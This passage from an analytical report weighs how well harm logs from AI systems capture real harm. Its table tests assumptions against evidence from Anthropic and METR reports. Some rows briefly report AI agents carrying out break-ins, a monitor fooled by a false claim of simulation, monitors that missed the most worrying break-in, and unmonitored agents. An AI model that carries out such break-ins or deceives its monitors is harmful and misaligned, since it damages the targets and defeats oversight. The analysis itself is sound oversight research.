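Public reports cannot show how much harm went undetected. Estimating that requires a random sample of traffic and readers who can recognise the harm. Anthropic's wider scan was much larger than any sample people could read, but it was not random. Claude did the final review, which included only transcripts with signs of internet access. Outside checks have also been narrow. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but covered only one month.

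The verdicts in the table therefore apply to the systems in these reports. The provider would have to check the same points on its own log.

| Assumption | Reported evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is rare in the log | Under 1 in 10,000 completions for each of four kinds of agent misbehaviour | Holds for those kinds; unknown for misuse by customers |
| Confirmed cases really are harmful | Investigators matched accounts to outside evidence; Anthropic changed its explanation of three break-ins but still considers them harmful | Probably holds; error rate unknown |
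| Every harmful output is equally likely to be confirmed | 133 million chats without biological-weapons filters; a monitor that accepted a false claim of simulation | Fails |
| Outputs more likely to be harmful are more likely to be confirmed | Monitors missed the most worrying break-in and caught the others, but this is a single case | Unknown |
| Confirmed cases are independent | Groups of linked accounts; four of seven break-in runs attacked one target | Fails |
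| Confirmed cases are up to date | Delays from 15 minutes to more than six months | Fails for some harms |
| Harmful outputs keep the same form | Attackers took up autonomous methods within a year | Fails |
| Benign outputs keep the same form | Anthropic cut off internet access in its evaluations | Fails for those evaluations; unknown for customer traffic |
| The log represents all traffic | Zero data retention, unmonitored agents and blocked actions | Fails in part |
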